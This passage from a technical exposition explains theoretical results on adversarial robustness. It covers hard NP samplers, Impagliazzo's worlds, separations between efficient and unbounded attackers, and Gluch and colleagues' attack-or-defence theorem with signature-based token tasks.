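A hard sampler has to raise the 68 per cent to nearly 100 and lower the 10 per cent to nearly zero. The proof first groups many independent formulas into a bundle. Solving the bundle means solving a share of its formulas halfway between α and β, which would be 390 in a bundle of 1,000 from the CIFAR-10 example. On average at least 680 of those formulas have a solution, so almost every bundle is solvable.

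An efficient solver can solve at most about 100 formulas per bundle on average. If it could solve more, an attacker with a single formula could hide it at a random position in a bundle of fresh ones, run the solver, and solve it with probability above α. A solver that averages at most 100 can solve 390 or more in at most 100/390 of bundles, or about 26 per cent. The preprint uses a cruder bound of 1 − ε/3, which is enough for the next step.

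Finally, the sampler joins many bundles into one formula, so a solver must solve every bundle to succeed. Garg and colleagues use a lemma that goes back to Andrew Yao's work on one-way functions to show that an efficient solver's chance of success then becomes negligible. If the chances simply multiplied, twenty bundles would reduce a 26 per cent chance to about two in a trillion. The joined formula is still almost always satisfiable, because the probability that any given bundle has no solution is exponentially small.

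The preprint misprints the lemma's starting condition. The proof requires that a solver succeed on a single puzzle with probability at most 1 − ε, not ε.

### Classifiers that keep a secret

The proof has a more serious gap for trained classifiers. The formula contains a full description of h, but the attacker in the game can only query h and so may be unable to write the formula down.

Efficient and unbounded attackers can be separated without computational hardness. Suppose each input consists of 2,000 equal bits, which determine the label, and a field of 200 random bits. The learner picks a secret 200-bit password and returns a classifier that takes the majority of the 2,000 bits, but reverses its answer if the field contains the password. An efficient attacker who can change up to 200 bits has to guess the password, and a million queries succeed with probability below 2⁻¹⁸⁰. An attacker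 with unlimited queries finds the password and succeeds on every input. If the password grows with the input length, this separation satisfies all five conditions.

Theorem 18 doesn't apply to this learner, because the password is visible in the formula and the solver can copy it out. If it did apply, it would prove that P differs from NP without any assumption. The proof is valid if L is also robust against attackers who can read the trained classifier. It is also valid for a single fixed classifier at each input length, since an attacking circuit can have that classifier built in. The signed classifier hₙ contains no secrets, so it is robust even against attackers who can read it.

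### Hard problems without known solutions

The formulas from Theorem 18 don't provide a one-way function, because the sampler doesn't produce solutions along with them. If a sampler used random bits r to produce a hard formula φ together with a solution, the function that maps r to φ would be one-way, because anyone who inverted it could run the sampler on the bits they found and get a solution to φ. In Theorem 18, running the sampler again yields only the training set and the test example, neither of which reveals a successful x′.

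By contrast, *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* shows that if an efficient robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it, then one-way functions exist, and in some cases so do forms of public-key encryption. This is because a source of labelled examples supplies problems together with their solutions, which cryptography needs.

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in how hard the problems in NP are. Nobody knows which one we live in. The worlds help describe the gap between the necessary assumption and the sufficient one.

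| World | What is true there | Can a separation exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something nearly as good holds | No |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but no efficient sampler produces them | No, by Theorem 18 |
| Pessiland | Efficient samplers produce hard problems, but there are no one-way functions | Yes for some classifiers, by the construction below |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Yes, from signatures |
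| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Yes, from signatures |

Garg and colleagues leave open whether a separation implies one-way functions. If it does, separations cannot exist in Pessiland. A short construction deduced here, which produces examples from any hard sampler for NP, suggests that a separation does not imply one-way functions.

1. Toss a fair coin for the label y and write it down many times.
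2. Add a field of zeros, long enough to hold an assignment for one of the sampler's formulas.
3. Draw a formula φ from the sampler and attach it in a strong error-correcting code.

The classifier decodes φ and takes the majority of the copies of y, but it reverses its answer if the field contains a satisfying assignment for φ. Suppose the budget is large enough to rewrite the field but too small to change the majority or the decoded formula. An unbounded attacker then finds a satisfying assignment, writes it into the field, and wins on almost every input. An efficient attacker would have to solve φ, so it almost never wins. The classifier uses no secret information and never rejects an input.

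A hard sampler is both necessary and sufficient for a separation. Any proof that every separation yields a one-way function would also have to show that Pessiland is impossible, which is a major open problem.

The classifier in this construction is a bad one, like the classifier with the planted signature backdoor. A classifier that used only the majority would resist both kinds of attacker. One-way functions allow more useful separations, because signatures built from them can protect a classifier that was already fragile.

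One-way functions are also unavoidable for some tasks on which the unbounded attacker defeats every accurate classifier, such as the one-bit signed task. Without one-way functions, an efficient attacker could find random bits that generate the given verification key and use them to sign the opposite bit, just as the unbounded attacker does. The construction for Pessiland doesn't settle whether every task of this kind requires one-way functions.

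## What if the attacker is only somewhat stronger than the defender?

The separations so far compare attackers with polynomial resources to attackers with unlimited ones. In practice both sides have limits, and the size of the gap between them matters. Gluch and colleagues measure each side's resources by the number of gates in its circuits or the number of labelled examples (samples) it draws. The October 2026 revision of their paper uses signatures to build a task on which every model published in advance fails, while a defender who does more computation after seeing the input succeeds.

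### Arbitrary inputs and flags

The attacker may submit any string, whereas in the signed problem it must perturb a natural input within a budget. Since there is no original input, the correct answer is the one for the submitted string. The defender answers the string and may also flag it. A flag is weaker than the rejection symbol ⋆ because it doesn't replace the answer. Flagging counts as a defence only if the defender flags the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones, and the definition doesn't limit how many natural inputs the defender flags.

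Gluch and colleagues define three notions, each for attackers and defenders of stated sizes.

- A *transferable attack* is a single attacker that fools every defender of a given size. All of them often answer its inputs wrongly, and none flags those inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.
- An *adversarial defence* publishes a model and a flagging rule before the attack, and keeps some data private. The attacker studies both and then chooses an input. Against every attacker of a given size, either the model mostly answers correctly or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a different rate.
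- An *active adversarial defence* also publishes a model, but it may compute further once the input arrives and give a different answer from the published model's.

### Either an attack or a defence

For tasks with two labels, Gluch and colleagues prove that a roughly quadratic gap in resources always produces a winner. Suppose that a circuit of about √S gates can learn the task with a small error ε. Then at least one of the following exists:

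- a transferable attack of about S gates that fools every defender of about √S gates;
- an adversarial defence of about S gates, plus the cost of running its model, that withstands every attacker of about √S gates.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this means a trillion gates against a million. The proof treats each input length separately, so it guarantees only that one of the two exists for at least half of all lengths, in a limiting sense.

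The guarantees are modest. For ε = 0.01, the attack makes every defender err at least 10 per cent of the time while keeping the flag rate within one percentage point of the rate on natural inputs. The defence either keeps the error below 25 per cent or shifts the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the rule flags half of all natural inputs, distinguishing a shift that small from chance would take about 400 million inputs.

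*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proved a version with a third possibility, a watermark. This is a classifier with secret test inputs on which anyone who copies it will err. The 2026 revision points out that such a watermark already implies a transferable attack, so only two possibilities remain. The revision also makes the attack much harder to notice. For an attack that causes 10 per cent error, the earlier proof guaranteed only that the flag rates were within 80 percentage points of each other.

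The 2024 paper gives defenders a rule of thumb that a budget of about T² is enough to build a defence against an attacker with budget T, whenever such a defence exists. This is best read as a statement about which circuits exist, since the proof doesn't provide a training method that finds them.

### A game between circuits

The proof sets up a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. One player picks an attacker and the other picks a defender, both with about √S gates. The defender scores for answering the attacker's inputs correctly and for flagging them at a different rate from natural inputs.

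Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if both players may choose at random, who commits first does not affect the outcome. So either some random mixture of attackers does well against every defender, or some random mixture of defenders does well against every attacker.

Such a mixture might involve a very large number of circuits. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that a much smaller mixture is nearly as good. The number of circuits it needs is proportional to the logarithm of the number of opposing strategies. There are roughly 2^(s log s) circuits with s gates, so a mixture of about s log s circuits is enough. Combining these into one circuit takes s² gates, up to logarithmic factors, which explains the quadratic gap.

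If the attackers win the game, their mixture is the transferable attack. If the defenders win, the defender must still publish an accurate model before the attack, as an adversarial defence requires. The defender publishes an ordinary trained classifier f and keeps the winning mixture private as a check on it. A secret coin toss determines whether the defender uses the mixture's own flags or flags every input on which the mixture and f disagree. Seeing f reveals nothing about the private mixture, since the attacker could have trained such a classifier itself.

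This check requires each input to have only one correct label. Then, if the mixture is right and f disagrees with it, f must be wrong. In a generative task, such as writing a summary, an input can have many valid answers, so f and the mixture can disagree and both be right.

### Tasks on each side

A simple threshold task can be defended against attackers with any amount of computing power. The inputs are whole numbers, and the label is 1 if the number is at least some secret k. The defender flags any number between the largest training example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The label is certain outside that interval, so an attacker can cause errors only with inputs that the defender flags. With enough training examples, few natural inputs fall in the interval.

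Encryption can turn any two-label task into one where the attacker wins. Gluch and colleagues attach a public key and an encryption of 0 to each input. They define the true label as the original label, reversed if the ciphertext decrypts to 1. This leaves the labels of natural inputs unchanged. The attacker takes a natural input and replaces its ciphertext with an encryption of a random bit. No efficient defender can tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1, so every efficient defender errs on about half of the attacker's inputs and can't usefully flag them.

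Attaching a signature to a task can protect a fragile classifier, while a ciphertext can make every efficient classifier fail. This failure depends on the scoring rule, because a classifier could ignore the ciphertext under the corrupted-input rule of Garg and colleagues.

### A task that uses up signatures

For generative tasks, Gluch and colleagues show that an active adversarial defence can succeed where every adversarial defence fails. One of their two tasks uses signatures as tokens that only the data source can issue.

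The source has a permanent key pair. Each token is a signature on the message 0 together with a fresh random string, so the source can issue as many different tokens as it likes. A question has a level ℓ and consists of

- one token σ;
- the number ℓ;
- a short proof that whoever made the question had ℓ different tokens.

The proof is a zero-knowledge SNARK, which anyone can check quickly and which reveals nothing about the tokens used to make it. A valid answer repeats σ and includes a proof of possessing at least ℓ + √ℓ tokens. For example, a question at level 100 needs an answer at level 110 or above. Malformed questions never count as errors.

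Most natural questions are easy. Half have level 1, a quarter have level 2, and so on, so fewer than one in a thousand exceed level 10. The source also encrypts half of its questions and their answers with fully homomorphic encryption, which hides the level but lets a model compute an encrypted answer from an encrypted question without decrypting either.

An unencrypted example reveals only one token, because the proofs hide the others. The number of tokens a party has therefore depends on how much data it has collected. Gluch and colleagues prove that an efficient party with s tokens, who has seen proofs for at most L tokens, can't prove possession of more than max(s, L) tokens.

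1. Because the proofs reveal nothing about the tokens, one can make all of them from a single pool of max(s, L) tokens without the party noticing.
2. If the party still proves possession of a larger number, an extraction procedure recovers that many different tokens from it.
3. At least one of these isn't in the pool, so it is a forgery.

The signatures must be strongly unforgeable, since a second signature on the same random string would count as another token.

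### Why every published model fails

A valid answer has the same form as a question, but at a higher level, so an attacker can turn a published model's answers into harder questions for the same model.

1. Take a token from an unencrypted example and use it to make a question at level 1.
2. Encrypt the question, run the published model on it, and decrypt the answer.
3. If the answer is valid, use it as the next question and repeat step 2.
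4. If the model fails on about log² n fresh encryptions of the same question in a row, stop and keep that question.

After m rounds, the level is about (m/2)². After about 2,000 rounds, a model built from a million tokens would need more tokens than it has, so it must fail at some point. It can't combine its own tokens with those used to make the question, because the question's proof doesn't reveal them.

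The attacker needs to decrypt the model's answers, but no one should be able to decrypt natural questions. Identity-based encryption makes this possible. It lets any string serve as a public key, and the source can compute the matching secret key. Each example is encrypted under one random string and comes with the secret key for a different string. The attacker collects these keys and encrypts its own questions under the matching strings. Testing the model on unencrypted questions wouldn't be enough, because a defender could publish a model that does better on encrypted ones.

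Finally, the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to send a new encryption of the question that defeated the model or an unencrypted natural question. Natural questions are also encrypted half the time, so no efficient flagging rule can distinguish the attacker's questions from natural ones. The model fails on at least about half of the new encryptions, which make up half of what the attacker sends, so its overall error is at least about 1/4.

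If the defender trains on K samples, the attacker needs only on the order of √K log² n samples to win, because it gets the hard questions from the model. But the constants in the proof are large. For n = 1,000 and base-2 logarithms, the attacker needs fewer than K samples only when K exceeds about 63 million.

### Why waiting for the question helps

An active adversarial defence succeeds on the same task against efficient attackers with at most K/4 samples. Its published model contains only proofs for up to K/4 tokens, so such an attacker can't make a valid question above level K/4. The hardest possible question therefore needs an answer at level

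K/4 + √(K/4) = K/4 + √K/2.

When the question arrives, the defender draws 4√K new samples and takes √K/2 tokens from them. It adds these to the K/4 tokens kept from training and makes one proof at exactly the required level. With this proof, the defender can answer every question the attacker could have made. If the question is encrypted, the defender computes the answer under the encryption without needing to know the level. The answer is correct except with negligible probability.

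| Quantity | Formula | For K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | K | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens kept from training | K/4 | 250,000 |
| Proofs in the published model | √K/2 | 500 |
| Hardest question the attacker can make | K/4 | 250,000 |
| New samples drawn after the question | 4√K | 4,000 |
| New tokens used | √K/2 | 500 |
| Level of the answer | K/4 + √K/2 | 250,500 |

Publishing the level-250,500 proof in advance wouldn't help, because the attacker could use it as a question that needs level 251,001.

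Gluch and colleagues take the extra tokens from new samples, but the defender could also have saved them during training. About half of the million training samples are unencrypted and provide around 500,000 tokens, of which the defence keeps only 250,000. The defender could set aside another 500 and leave them out of the published model. By this reasoning, the defence works because the attacker hasn't seen the final proof, and new data isn't strictly necessary.

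The guarantee covers a single exchange. If the attacker could turn the reply into another question, the defender would need about 500 more tokens for each further round.

### The same separation in running time

A companion task replaces tokens with the steps of a long computation that parallel processing can't speed up much. A question contains the state of the computation after ℓ steps, with a proof that the state is correct. A valid answer gives a correct state at least √ℓ steps later.

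Here the defender can answer by continuing from the state in the question. If training uses a circuit of size S, answering takes S^(1/(2η)) gates times a polynomial in n, where η is between 1/2 and 1. As η approaches 1, parallel processing helps less and the exponent approaches 1/2. This defence withstands attackers of size aS for any constant a. However, no model published by a defender of size S does well against all attackers whose size is about S^(1/(2η)) times the computation needed to run the model times a polynomial in n.

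In this task, the defender has to compute after seeing the question. Work saved from training isn't enough, because an attacker several times larger than the training circuit can run the computation further than the defender did.

This task has neither an adversarial defence nor a transferable attack at these sizes. A transferable attack would have to fool every defender of about S^(1/(2η)) gates, but the answering step is itself a defender of that size and doesn't need a published model. The attack-or-defence result for classification therefore doesn't extend to generative tasks when the resource gap is somewhat less than quadratic.

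Gluch and colleagues present the result as formal evidence that more computation at test time can improve robustness, which Zaremba and colleagues had observed in experiments in 2025. The theorem applies to specially built tasks and doesn't show that language models benefit for the same reason.

### Signatures as a limit on output

In the signed problem, unforgeability protects inputs from alteration. In the token task, the attacker can write any question, and unforgeability limits the level anyone can reach with a given amount of data. This limit applies to the published model as well as the attacker, which is why the model fails and the active defence succeeds.

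The two constructions also need different kinds of keys. The signed problem uses fresh key pairs, so anyone can produce new examples. If the token task did the same, anyone could make tokens, and the number of tokens would no longer measure the amount of data. The source in the token task therefore has to keep a permanent signing key, and the guarantees are averages over random keys.

The token task requires much stronger assumptions than the signed problem, for which one-way functions are enough:

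- strongly unforgeable signatures;
- zero-knowledge SNARKs from which one can extract the tokens behind a successful proof;
- identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, with an additional condition that ensures correct results on ciphertexts the attacker has made.

Extraction is the most delicate of these requirements. Gluch and colleagues note that if a powerful form of program obfuscation exists, extraction is implausible for provers with arbitrary extra information. Their proof needs extraction only for provers whose extra information consists of a verification key, honest signatures and random bits.

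The running-time task doesn't need signatures. It assumes a computation that resists parallel speed-ups, proofs that anyone can extend one step at a time, and homomorphic encryption whose running time per gate doesn't grow with the depth of the computation. In many existing schemes that time does grow, which would make the answering step too slow for the stated bound.

### Smaller gaps

It remains open whether classification needs a quadratic gap. The squaring in the proof comes from combining many small circuits into one, and a different argument might avoid it. The token and running-time tasks can't resolve the question, because with unique labels a defender can convert an active defence into an ordinary one. The defender publishes a model, runs the active defence privately, and raises a flag when the two disagree. A classification task with neither an attack nor a defence at a smaller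 gap would need a different construction.

For generative tasks, the counterexample applies only when the gap between attacker and defender is less than quadratic. It doesn't show whether every generative task has an attack or a defence when the gap is quadratic or larger, and the proof for classification doesn't apply to generative tasks.

An earlier version of the paper included a related conjecture that every task with an adversarial attack also has a transferable one. The token task is a counterexample if the attack has to transfer to slightly stronger defenders, since a defender can stop the attack with about √K extra samples. It doesn't refute the conjecture if the attack only has to work against defenders with the same resources.
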